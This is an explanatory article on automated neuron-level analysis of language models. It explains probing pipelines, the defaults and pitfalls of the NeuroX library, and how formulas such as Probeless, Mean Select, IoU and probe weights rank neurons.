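# Automated neuron-level analysis of language models: how the pipelines work and what their results can show

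## Neurons, probes and the question the pipeline asks

Neuron-level analysis is the study of language models through the individual numbers, called neurons, that they compute as they process text. An automated pipeline runs a model over labelled text, records these numbers, trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them, and lists the neurons that matter most for the prediction. The labels might mark the tense of a verb, the language of a sentence, or whether an answer is false.

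### From tokens to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model starts from a vector for each token, an ordered list of numbers set during training.

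The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another, so the vector for "bat" is different if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received. The running total, which builds up from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. In a chatbot, a final step converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

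### Three things called a neuron

The word "neuron" has at least three meanings in this literature, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean.

In the broadest usage, a neuron is one position in a vector. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies the word to a single dimension of the output of any network component. Its example is BERT-base, a language model Google released in 2018. Each layer of BERT-base outputs a vector of 768 numbers per token, so each layer has 768 neurons. Each attention head has 64 neurons, and several heads run in parallel within the attention part of a layer.

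Much recent work means a number inside the feed-forward part instead. That part multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix W_in, which gives a longer list of numbers. It passes each of these through a fixed non-linear function σ, then multiplies by a second matrix W_out to get back to the original length:

output = σ(x W_in) W_out

The numbers in the middle, σ(x W_in), are the hidden units, and the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reserves the word "neuron" for them. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. One determines how strongly the unit responds to the incoming vector, and the other is the direction that the unit adds to the running total. (Papers call these vectors rows or columns depending on how they write their matrices.) In the many current models that have an extra matrix to scale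 the hidden units, the neuron is the number that enters the last matrix. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,240 neurons in each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, which makes 348,160 in total.

Hidden units attract attention partly because researchers can study both what activates them and how they affect the model's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) groups findings this way. On the input side, some units respond to Python code or French text, and others respond only at certain positions. On the output side, some units push the model towards writing in a particular language.

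The last meaning concerns the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, and not the numbers that change with the text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define a neuron as "a single row or column of a parameter matrix", in the attention part as well as the feed-forward part. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) has a similar definition for attention alone: a row of the query, key or value matrix, or a column of the output matrix. (The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix what it draws, and the output matrix how the result enters the running total.)

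This last definition makes little practical difference in the feed-forward part. Zhao and colleagues point out that switching off unit k in the matrix before the hidden layer has the same effect as switching it off in the matrix after, since both set hidden number k to zero. They need a separate, approximate formula for the query and key matrices. The products of these matrices go through a function that divides each token's attention among the other tokens, so removing one column can change the whole division.

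Results about one kind of neuron do not carry over to another. For example, suppose the running total for a token is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 0.0). A hidden unit with the value 2 and the output direction (0.1, 0.3, 0.0, −0.2) adds (0.2, 0.6, 0.0, −0.4), so the total becomes (0.4, −0.4, 0.5, −0.4). Setting the hidden unit to zero removes exactly what that unit added. Setting the second dimension of the layer's output to zero removes −0.4, which is the sum of the unit's 0.6 and the −1.0 left by everything before it.

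The same example bears on the common question of whether a model's information about a property is localized (carried by a few neurons) or distributed (spread over many). Here one hidden unit changes three of the four output dimensions. If only that hidden unit responded to past tense, two researchers could reach different but correct conclusions, because one examining hidden units would call past tense localized, while one examining the layer's output might well call it distributed.

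Percentages have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues report that switching off 0.13% of neurons destroyed two models' ability to summarize text in several languages. Cavus and colleagues select about 0.03 neurons per thousand in one of their tests. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues count rows and columns of attention and feed-forward matrices as neurons, while Cavus and colleagues count hidden units.

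### Finding the neurons for past tense

Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons for past tense. Past tense is the concept, the labelled property whose neurons the researcher is looking for. The researcher collects sentences and labels each verb as past or not past. For example, "published" in "The committee published its report" is a positive example, and "recognizes" in "The committee recognizes the problem" is a negative one.

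Next the researcher runs the model over the sentences and records the activations at each verb. An activation is the value that a neuron takes on a given token. One layer of BERT-base gives 768 activations for "published" and another 768 for "recognizes". Some concepts belong to a whole passage rather than a word, and for these the researcher has to combine activations across tokens. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for instance, averages a neuron's activations over the string.

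The third step is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations while the language model stays fixed. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the verb is past. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on verbs that were not in the training data.

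A linear probe of this sort has one weight per neuron. Sorting the neurons by the absolute value of their weights gives a neuron ranking, and the first k neurons in it are the top-k neurons. The sign is ignored because a neuron that reliably goes negative on past verbs is as informative as one that reliably goes positive. Other scoring formulas can produce different rankings.

At least one real system has such a neuron. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) examined an English-to-Arabic translation model that was an LSTM, a design that predates the transformer and processes text one word at a time. One neuron tended to take positive values on "recognizes", "recalls" and "commemorate" and negative values on "published", "disbursed" and "held". It predicted tense with an F1 score of 0.56. F1 combines the share of detections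 that are correct with the share of cases detected, and a perfect score is 1, so the neuron was a useful but far from perfect signal of tense.

The neuron was also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s" like the verb "recognizes". So it responded in part to spelling. But spelling alone cannot explain its response to "held", which has no "-ed". Bau and colleagues took this irregular verb as a sign that the neuron captures context, though a model trained on many examples of "held" might also have associated the whole word with the past.

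### Where the method came from

People analysed how neural networks handle the past tense long before transformers existed. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, recall that Rumelhart and McClelland built a network in 1986 to learn English past-tense forms. They analysed a reduced version with eight input and eight output units, which was small enough to describe exhaustively, something that became impossible as networks grew.

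Probing took its place, and by the time of Belinkov and Glass's survey it was the most common way to connect a network with a linguistic property. Researchers froze the trained network, recorded its vectors on labelled text and trained a classifier on them. In one example from the survey, Shi and colleagues probed two translation models in 2016 and found that the vectors held a good deal of syntactic information, with local features in the lower layer and more abstract ones in the upper. These probes used the whole vector, so a high score meant only that the information was somewhere among several hundred numbers, and researchers usually didn't analyse it further.

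Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) drew attention to single neurons with an OpenAI paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a logistic regression on its units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. One unit stood out, and a threshold on it alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When they held the unit at a positive or negative value while the model wrote, the reviews it produced mostly had the matching sentiment. In its announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI credited this neuron with "almost all of the sentiment signal".

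That last claim went too far. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest took the released model, deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences barely changed, going from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of these were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. The sentiment neuron predicts sentiment fairly well by itself, but a classifier does just as well using only the other 4,095 neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the model as it generated text, so their result doesn't contradict Radford and colleagues' finding about the generated reviews.

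Researchers found the sentiment neuron by inspecting the weights and noticing that one was very large. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, made the search systematic. They recorded the activations of translation and language models on 20,000 sentences, trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, and ranked every neuron by its weights in the probes. The number of neurons needed varied by property, with determiners such as "the" much more localized than verbs. This study and Bau and colleagues' study, which came from the same group of researchers, also ranked neurons without labels, on the assumption that a neuron matters if separately trained models contain neurons that behave like it.

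The method has changed little since. Cavus and colleagues' version from September 2026 starts with responses that a model got right or wrong, computes a score for each of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 hidden units, fits a logistic regression and keeps the units with nonzero weights. On one set of trivia questions, nine units remained.

### Encoded information and used information

The pipeline finds the neurons from which a simple classifier can best predict a label. People usually want to answer a different question, namely which neurons the model relies on to do something, such as putting a verb in the right tense.

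A model encodes information if a researcher can predict that information from its activations, whether or not the model uses it. The model uses the information if altering it changes the output in the expected way. A probe can show only that information is encoded, because the researcher supplies the labels and trains the probe after the model is finished, without altering any of the steps that produce the model's output.

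Tense shows how easily information can be encoded. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on whole vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and reached an F1 score of 1.0 for tense. The score was already above 0.9 on the vectors that enter the first layer, before any attention or feed-forward computation. English verbs mostly show their tense in their form, so a probe can recover tense from any vector that preserves the identity of the words. The high score on its own is therefore not evidence that later layers use tense.

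Encoded information can also fail to reach the output. Belinkov and Glass cite a 2017 study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, in which a classifier correctly predicted tense from a translation model's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense.

Showing that a model uses the information requires changing the neurons and looking at the output. Bau and colleagues altered one neuron and turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of false medical answers, describes a signal that many neurons repeat, so removing one of them may have no effect even if the model depends on the signal as a whole. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated concepts, and changing it may disturb all of them.

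The distinction between information that neurons encode and information that the model uses matters for what people hope to do with a ranking of neurons. Besides understanding models, Dalvi, Sajjad, Cavus and their colleagues mention editing a stored fact, removing bias, pruning neurons to make a model smaller, and auditing a model for unwanted behaviour. In MIT CSAIL's *Putting neural networks under the microscope*, a news article about the early work, Belinkov suggested that tracing the neurons for gender might help correct translations that make every doctor a man and every nurse a woman. Encoded information is enough for an auditor who only wants a warning when an answer is likely to be false, provided the probe keeps working on new text. Editing and debiasing require neurons that the model uses, and pruning requires some assurance that the model does not use the neurons to be removed.

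## What the software does at each step, and what its defaults decide

A search for past-tense neurons also requires decisions about which piece of a split word to record, which words to count as negative examples and how long to train the probe. Analysis software has a default for each of these, which applies unless the researcher changes it.

The Python library NeuroX is useful for studying such defaults because it covers the whole run and its code is open. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) presents it as the first toolkit for interpreting language models neuron by neuron. To start a run, the researcher names a model and supplies a file with one sentence per line. The library saves the activations and merges the values for the pieces of each word. The researcher then adds labels or writes a rule that the library uses to make them.

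In the paper, every ranking method has the same three functions for the remaining steps. `train_probe` takes activations and labels and returns a probe, `evaluate_probe` scores the probe on other data, and `get_neuron_ordering` returns the neurons sorted by importance. For methods that compute a ranking without training anything, `train_probe` only stores the data.

The functions in NeuroX's current documentation are less uniform. Only the Gaussian probe has a function called `train_probe`, and that function's description seems to come from the linear probe, since it mentions logistic regression. The linear probe, which is the most common kind, has two training functions with other names, so a script that follows the paper exactly would fail on it.

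### Which numbers the library records

By default, NeuroX saves the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and the output of every layer. For BERT-base, that makes 13 vectors of 768 numbers per word, or 9,984 neurons. These neurons are dimensions of the embeddings and layer outputs, not hidden units of a feed-forward block. Dalvi and colleagues' paper describes a second extractor that can record any component of a model, but NeuroX's documentation lists only the first.

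Including the embeddings affects what a ranking means, because an embedding in BERT depends on the token and its position but not on the rest of the sentence. A top neuron from this level therefore shows nothing about how the model uses context. One of the example neurons in Dalvi and colleagues' paper, for verbs in "-ing", is in BERT's layer 0, which is the embeddings if the paper uses the library's numbering. The words that activate it most are "requiring", "eliminating", "creates", "citing" and "happening".

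The same option shifts the numbering of the neurons. In BERT-base, neuron 1,000 (counting from zero) is dimension 232 of the first layer's output if the embeddings are included, and dimension 232 of the second layer's output if they are not. Anyone who reuses a published list of neurons needs to know which setting produced it.

The library saves every neuron's value for every word, which can take a lot of storage. At 4 bytes per value, 9,984 values per word take about 40 kilobytes, so 500,000 words take about 20 gigabytes. Saving the 348,160 hidden units of Gemma 3 4B for 500,000 tokens would take about 700 gigabytes. The library therefore has a 16-bit mode, which halves the space.

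A 16-bit number keeps only about three significant digits. Between 1,024 and 2,048 it can represent only whole numbers, and its largest finite value is 65,504. This hardly matters for a neuron whose values lie between −2 and 2. But if a neuron takes the value 1,500.1 on past verbs and 1,500.4 on other verbs, both become 1,500. The library converts the numbers back to 32 bits before it trains the probe, but this doesn't restore the lost digits. The code uses 32 bits by default, but the accompanying description lists the default as 16, so the saved file is worth checking.

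### One value per word

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, while most linguistic labels apply to whole words. NeuroX can use the first piece's activations, the last piece's or the average. By default, it uses the last piece's.

Dalvi and colleagues use the example of "Mauritians", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s", and GPT-2's into "M", "aur", "it" and "ians". Under the default, a researcher looking for nationality neurons would record the vector for "s" in BERT and the vector for "ians" in GPT-2. Attention brings in information from the other pieces, so the vector for "s" represents more than the letter. But it still differs from the vector for "ians" for reasons unrelated to nationality, and a comparison of the two models would include that difference.

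The other settings also have problems. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector for a word's first piece can't reflect the pieces that follow. If a tokenizer splits a verb just before its "-ed", the ending doesn't affect the first piece's vector.

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces produces a vector that the model never computed. Suppose a neuron takes the value 4 on the piece "ed" and 0 on every other piece. Its average is 2 for a verb split into two pieces, one of them "ed", and 1 for a verb split into four. Rare words tend to have more pieces, so the average partly measures how rare the word is.

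Punctuation causes a less obvious error. The library splits text into words at spaces, so it treats "left." in "The train left." as one word. The tokenizer makes the full stop a separate piece, and the library by default uses only the last piece of each word, so it stores the full stop's activations as those of the verb. Putting a space before each punctuation mark prevents this. Many annotated corpora already have these spaces, but text copied from a web page does not.

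The software also loses some data. If the tokenizer drops an unusual character that stands alone as a word, the library prints a warning and saves a vector of zeros for it. The library also truncates sentences that exceed the model's maximum length. NeuroX's loading function then deletes sentences whose words, labels and activations differ in number, and stops with an error only if there are more than 100 of them. The sentences lost to length are the longest in the corpus, so they are not a random sample.

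### Labels that follow the spelling

A researcher can label words by hand or use a corpus that linguists have annotated. If neither is available, the library can label words using a word list, a regular expression (a pattern of characters) or a small Python function. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' paper includes a function that marks every word ending in "ing".

That function also marks "king", "thing" and "morning". Another example in the paper is a pattern for numbers that accepts only words made up entirely of digits. It would label "7.567" and "14.24" as negative, yet both are among the top words for number neurons elsewhere in the same paper. (Those neurons presumably came from a corpus with hand-made labels.)

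A longer list of exceptions would fix "king", but the rule would still mislabel some uses of words whose label depends on context, because NeuroX gives it only the word, without the sentence. For example, "read" is past tense in "she read it yesterday" and present tense in "they read it every day", and "building" can be a noun or a verb.

If a rule assigns labels by spelling alone, a probe can reach a perfect score by recognizing words or their endings. The ranking then lists neurons that help identify spellings, and calling them grammar neurons requires further evidence.

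The example neurons in the 2023 paper show how hard it is to tell grammar from spelling. For a past-tense neuron in RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, the top five words are "supplied", "deposited", "supervised", "paled" and "summoned", all ending in "-ed". A neuron in another model, XLNet, supposedly responds to third-person verbs such as "achieves", but its list includes the noun "installments". Bau and colleagues' tense neuron also responded to nouns ending in "-s". Correctly labelled examples of irregular verbs such as "held" and nouns such as "bed" would help separate tense from spelling.

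### The other side of the comparison

A probe learns to tell positive examples from negative ones, so what it learns depends as much on the negatives as on the positives. NeuroX's labelling function treats every word that doesn't match the rule as a negative. For a past-tense rule, the negatives would include "the", commas and people's names along with present-tense verbs. Because most of these aren't verbs, a probe could do well just by detecting verbs, and its top neurons would then be verb neurons. Comparing past verbs only with other verbs, as in the earlier example of "published" and "recognizes", prevents this.

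This function also leaves the classes unbalanced. If 3% of the words in a text are past-tense verbs, a probe that labels every word "not past" scores 97% on accuracy, the library's default measure. The library prints a warning if there are fewer negatives than positives, but not if there are fewer positives than negatives, which is far more common.

A separate function, `create_tensors`, can balance the data by randomly discarding examples from the larger class. With several classes, it cuts each one to the size of the smallest, so if the rarest tag has 12 examples, only 12 of every tag remain. Balancing also changes what the score means. A probe that correctly classifies 90% of past verbs and 90% of other words has 90% accuracy on balanced data. In 1,000 words of ordinary text with 30 past verbs, it would find 27 and wrongly flag 97 other words, so only about 22% of its detections would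 be correct.

The order of the examples can also matter. The labelling function saves all the positives first, then all the negatives, and NeuroX's training code goes through the file in order, 32 words at a time. With 10,000 positives and 90,000 negatives, each pass would start with 312 all-positive batches and end with 2,812 all-negative ones. The code adjusts the probe's weights after every batch, so training always finishes with a long series of adjustments towards "not past". A researcher who used the first 80% of such a file for training and the last 20% for testing would have no positive test examples. Shuffling the examples before splitting them avoids both problems.

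### The same words in training and test data

The researcher also has to divide the data into training and test sets, usually by sentence, so that no sentence appears in both. But common verbs still appear in both. If "published" occurs 40 times in the training data, always labeled "past", the probe can learn to recognize that word and will then be right about every "published" in the test data.

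When the same words appear in both the training and test sets, high accuracy might come from a general signal of past tense or from memorizing individual words. Splitting by word type, so that every occurrence of "published" falls in the same set, makes the test harder to pass by memorization. High accuracy could still come from spelling, because an unseen regular verb also ends in "-ed". A rule based on a short word list may also yield too few word types to split.

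NeuroX includes a function that builds a control task by giving each word type a random label. A probe's accuracy on this task shows how well it can do through memorization alone. A standard run does not include this task, so the researcher has to build the control labels and train a second probe on them.

If a label occurs in the test data but not in the training data, NeuroX replaces it with a class the researcher specifies, usually the most common one. With part-of-speech tags, a word with a rare tag might then count as a noun, and the probe would be scored as correct for predicting "noun".

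### Training the probe

The linear probe in NeuroX trains for ten passes over the data, whether or not the weights have settled. It applies no regularization (a penalty on large weights) unless the researcher requests it. The studies that the method comes from did use regularization. Radford and colleagues used L1, a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The 2018 work by Dalvi's group combined L1 with L2, a penalty that tends to spread weight over neurons with similar activations.

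Without a penalty on its weights, a probe with thousands of inputs can often fit the same labels in many ways, with different neurons receiving the large weights. A researcher who adds an L1 penalty has to choose its strength. A strong penalty concentrates the weight on a few neurons and makes the concept look localized, while a weak one leaves the weight on many neurons and makes the same concept look distributed.

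The library sums the penalty over every weight in the probe, so a penalty strength that suits a small probe may be too high for a large one. A two-class probe on one layer of BERT-base has 1,536 weights, while a probe for 40 part-of-speech tags on all 13 levels has 399,360. If a study uses the same strength for tense and for named entities and finds that tense needs fewer neurons, the difference may therefore come from the penalty.

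An L2 penalty strength copied from other software can also have a different effect in NeuroX. Most programs define the penalty as the sum of the squared weights, while NeuroX uses the square root of that sum, ‖w‖. The developers note that this makes no difference apart from scaling, but the scaling depends on the trained weights. A strength λ on ‖w‖ pulls the weights toward zero as strongly as a strength λ / (2‖w‖) on ‖w‖². Since ‖w‖ varies from task to task, no single conversion factor works for all of them.

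The library also trains on raw activations, without putting the neurons on a common scale. A neuron whose values are ten times larger needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect on the prediction. The ranking uses the absolute size of the weights, so a neuron's rank depends on both how useful it is and how large its values are. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training would remove the influence of scale, but the researcher has to do it separately.

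### Scores, and the choice of layer

`evaluate_probe` reports accuracy by default and can report F1 and a few other measures. It can also give a score for each class, which is easy to misread. The score for the past-tense class, for example, is the percentage of actual past-tense verbs that the probe labels correctly, so a probe that labels every word as past would score 100%.

Researchers often train a separate probe on each layer and report the best one. Part of that layer's lead is usually luck. Suppose all 13 levels of BERT-base have a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher tests each on 200 verbs. Each score would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the 13 errors were independent, the highest score would be about 85% on average. In practice the layers share the same test verbs and much of the same information, so the bias is smaller but still upward. Choosing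 the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

Publishing the scores for all the layers helps readers judge the choice of layer. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), which looks for neurons involved in grammar, does this. In one series, layer 10 scores 0.69, and layers 12 to 15 score 0.78, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.82. The rise from layer 10 looks substantial, but the gap of 0.02 between layers 14 and 15 is a much weaker basis for saying where grammar is located.

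### From weights to an ordered list

The last function returns all the neurons in order, but this ranking is less precise than it looks. NeuroX ranks neurons in groups instead of simply sorting them by weight. The first group holds the first 1% of the total weight, the next brings the total to 2%, and so on. The order within each group is arbitrary.

In the documentation's example, the first group contains neurons 2, 52 and 134, and the second contains neurons 4, 123, 130 and 567. Every neuron in the first group ranks above every neuron in the second, but neuron 2 is not necessarily more important than neuron 134. If the weights of 9,984 neurons were nearly equal, each group would contain about 100 neurons, so the "top 10" would depend mostly on how the program stored them. The function also returns the boundaries between groups and lets researchers choose smaller steps.

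If the probe has several classes, each group combines the top neurons for every class, so a neuron near the top of a part-of-speech ranking may matter for only one tag.

Another function is meant to select neurons whose weight exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest weight, but NeuroX's code divides the largest weight by that number instead of multiplying. To get neurons above half the maximum weight, a user has to enter 2, because entering 0.5 sets the threshold at twice the maximum and returns an empty list.

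### Groups of similar neurons

In large models, several neurons often carry the same information. Dalvi and colleagues suggest removing redundant neurons before training the probe. The library measures how strongly each pair of neurons correlates across the text, groups those that correlate strongly, and keeps one neuron from each group. By default it ignores the sign of the correlation, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions can also be put in the same group.

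Keeping only one neuron from each group of correlated neurons gives the probe fewer inputs and makes it easier to train. NeuroX picks that neuron at random, so two runs on the same data can return different lists. The default correlation threshold of 0.5 is fairly loose. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance, so the discarded one may carry information that the other lacks.

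The list may also leave out neurons that carry the information. If five neurons remain at the top and each represents a group of ten, the information is in 50 neurons. Reporting that five neurons encode the concept would make it seem more localized than it is. Switching off those five in the model would leave the other 45 active.

### Inspecting the result

Dalvi and colleagues' paper describes an analysis module for checking the result. The module colours a text according to a neuron's activations and lists the words that activate the neuron most, which is where the lists of "-ed" verbs came from. The list can suggest what a neuron responds to, but it leaves out context, so it is a poor way to tell whether the neuron responds to tense or to spelling. The coloured text is more informative because it shows the whole sentence.

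The paper also mentions measures of how much different ranking methods agree. NeuroX's documentation for the module lists plots, top words and visualization, but not these measures.

### Ablation of the probe

The library includes functions for ablation, in which a researcher sets chosen neurons to zero or removes them. These functions operate on the table of saved activations after the language model has finished running, so they cannot change its output. In Dalvi and colleagues' paper, ablation means keeping only the selected neurons in the trained probe and measuring how much the probe's accuracy falls. Because the word usually suggests an experiment on a language model, a paper that reports "ablating the top neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 60%" should specify whether that accuracy is the probe's or the language model's.

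Even within the probe, setting a neuron to zero can bias the answers. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 and an average value of 3.0 on past verbs and 2.8 on other words. Setting it to zero removes the difference of 0.2, but it also lowers the probe's total by about 2.9 for every word, which may be enough to turn most answers into "not past". Accuracy could fall sharply even though the neuron carried little information about tense. Retraining the probe without the neuron avoids this.

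The choice of value also matters in real models. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports attempts to switch off neurons associated with particular languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting them to 0 did not have the required effect, so the researchers used −1. In Mistral-Nemo, nothing between 0 and −2 worked, so they used −2.5. Researchers who tried only 0 might have concluded that the neurons did not matter.

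Dalvi and colleagues write that most of the methods in the library rely on correlations between neurons and the input, and that one possible problem is "faithfulness with respect to the knowledge used by the model". They regard this as a limitation of the research methods in general, not of their toolkit. That is fair, since any library that used the same methods would have the same problem.

### Other tools, and what researchers use now

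The 2023 library replaced a 2019 program of the same name, which had a graphical interface but supported only one machine-translation library and one ranking method. Three other tools overlap with the 2023 library. diagNNose (2020) is a Python library for recording activations, training probes and tracing predictions back to the input. Ecco (2021) plots activations and shows which input words influenced a prediction. DeepDecipher (2023) is a website and programming interface for looking up individual hidden units in feed-forward blocks.

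| Tool | Main use | Ranks neurons for a labelled concept |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroX, 2019 version | Graphical exploration of translation models | Yes, by one method |
| NeuroX, 2023 version | Full run in Python, from text to ranking | Yes, by several methods |
| diagNNose | Probes on whole vectors, attribution to the input | No |
| Ecco | Visualization of activations and influential words | No |
| DeepDecipher | Looking up what activates a given hidden unit | No |

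diagNNose handles one of the earlier problems better. The labelling rule in diagNNose receives the sentence's number, the word's position and the example it belongs to, so it can take context into account. A researcher could write a rule that labels "read" differently in different sentences.

NeuroX is still available, but its developers appear to have stopped working on it. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the code as October 4, 2023. A second, undated Ecosyste.ms record, *neurox*, shows one new issue and no proposed code changes in the preceding year, and 28 downloads in a month. The download count covers only the packaged version, so it misses anyone who copied the code directly.

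NeuroX's page on the Python Package Index still lists 1.0.9 as the latest version. The documentation site named in the 2023 paper omits the control task and the Gaussian probe from its list of modules, but a newer site includes both. The code that the newer site presents as the stable version uses `np.int`, a data type that the numerical library NumPy removed in December 2022, so with a current NumPy it stops with an error while preparing the data.

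For experiments on large current models, researchers commonly use TransformerLens or NNsight, two open-source Python libraries that can record and overwrite activations while a model is running. By overwriting activations, researchers can test whether the model's own output changes. They still have to choose the labels, data split and penalty themselves, so most of the errors described above can also occur with these libraries.

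AI agents can also run experiments on neurons. MAIA, which MIT researchers introduced in 2024, uses a vision-language model to design and run tests on individual neurons in image models and to revise its hypotheses.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) starts with millions of varied prompts instead of a labelled concept and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's output on each prompt. It links neurons that often contribute to the output on the same prompts, then uses an algorithm to find closely connected groups. The researchers interpret the groups only after finding them, which keeps faulty labels out of the search. The groups cover a substantial fraction of the prompts, but many prompts remain unexplained, perhaps because some computations involve too many neurons to form a small group or because the search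 missed the relevant neurons.

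## How neurons are scored, with a worked example

Ranking neurons requires a formula that turns each neuron's activations into a single score. Researchers have proposed many such formulas, and they can produce different rankings even on simple data.

This example uses three invented neurons and a dataset in which half the verbs are past tense. Neuron A averages 10 on past-tense verbs and 8 on the others, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. Neuron B averages 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. Neuron C is an exact copy of B. Within each group, each neuron's values are normally distributed, and A's values are independent of B's.

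A cutoff at 9 on neuron A classifies about 58% of the verbs correctly, which is little better than guessing. A cutoff at 0 on neuron B makes about three errors in ten million verbs. A ranking for past tense should therefore put B and C far ahead of A.

### Comparing average activations

The simplest formula needs no classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, named it Probeless. It takes the neuron's average activation q(z) on the words with each label z, and adds up the differences:

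score = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, over all pairs of labels

With two labels, this is the difference between the two averages. Neuron A scores 2, while B and C score 1 each, so Probeless ranks A first even though it is nearly useless. The score doesn't account for how much a neuron varies within each group, and A's difference of 2 is small compared with its standard deviation of 5.

Dividing each score by the neuron's standard deviation over all the verbs corrects this. With balanced classes, the overall variance is the variance within each group plus the square of half the difference between the group averages. That gives a standard deviation of √(25 + 1) ≈ 5.10 for A and √(0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 0.51 for B and C. The new scores are about 0.39 for A and 1.96 for B and C, which is the right order. The highest possible score is 2, so this scale hardly separates a very good neuron from a perfect one. Dividing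 by the standard deviation within each group gives 0.4 for A and 10 for B and C, which better reflects how far A is from the other two.

Scale therefore affects Probeless rankings, as it does rankings by weight. This is not always a problem, because a neuron with large values can have a large effect on later layers. Probeless does comparatively well in tests that change the neurons and examine the model's output.

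With three labels, the Probeless score is always twice the difference between the highest and lowest averages. A neuron that averages 0, 0 and 3 on past, present and future verbs scores 6, as does a neuron that averages 0, 1.5 and 3. The first neuron separates only the future from the other two tenses, while the second could help separate all three.

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) gives the two-label formula without the absolute value. Sorting by that version from highest to lowest wrongly puts a neuron that reliably goes negative on past verbs at the bottom.

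The same paper introduced Mean Select, which adjusts for scale in a different way:

score = (average on concept words − average on other words) / (maximum − minimum on concept words)

If a neuron's values on 1,000 past verbs follow a bell curve, the maximum and minimum are typically about 6.5 standard deviations apart. Neuron A would therefore score about 0.06 and neuron B about 1.5. But the range depends on only two words. If B took the value 30 on a single past verb, its score would fall to about 0.03, below A's.

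### Counting when a neuron is active

Another approach treats each neuron as a switch that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, compared such switches with labelled concepts by intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (words where the neuron is on and the concept is present) / (words where either is true)

A score of 1 means the neuron is on for exactly the words that have the concept. Mu and Andreas, following earlier work on image models, started from a neuron and searched for the concept that matched it best. Fan and colleagues instead started from a concept and ranked the neurons by their IoU with it.

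The result depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0, neuron B scores almost exactly 1 and neuron A scores about 0.50. Neuron A's activation is above 0 on nearly every verb, and a neuron that is always on gets a score equal to the share of words that have the concept. Fan and colleagues warn that IoU may select such neurons. A neuron that detected a third of the past verbs with no false positives would score only 0.33, below neuron A.

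For image models, Mu and Andreas set each neuron's threshold so that the neuron was on for only 0.5% of the inputs. With that threshold, B would score 0.010 on the example data and A about 0.008. Half of the verbs are past tense, so a neuron that is on for 0.5% of verbs can match at most 1% of the past-tense ones. For a language model whose hidden units could not go below zero, they used a threshold of 0. IoU counts only high activations, so it also misses neurons whose activation is low when a concept is present.

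### Weights of a linear probe

All the scores so far treat each neuron separately. A linear probe considers the neurons together. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the labels. The λ₁ term is the L1 penalty and the λ₂ term is the L2 penalty; using both gives an elastic-net penalty. Whichever penalty is used, a neuron's score is the absolute value of its weight.

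The choice of penalty reflects an assumption about how the model spreads a concept across neurons. L1 suits a concept carried by a few specialized neurons, while L2 suits one carried by groups of correlated neurons. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties in 2018 because they expected to find both patterns.

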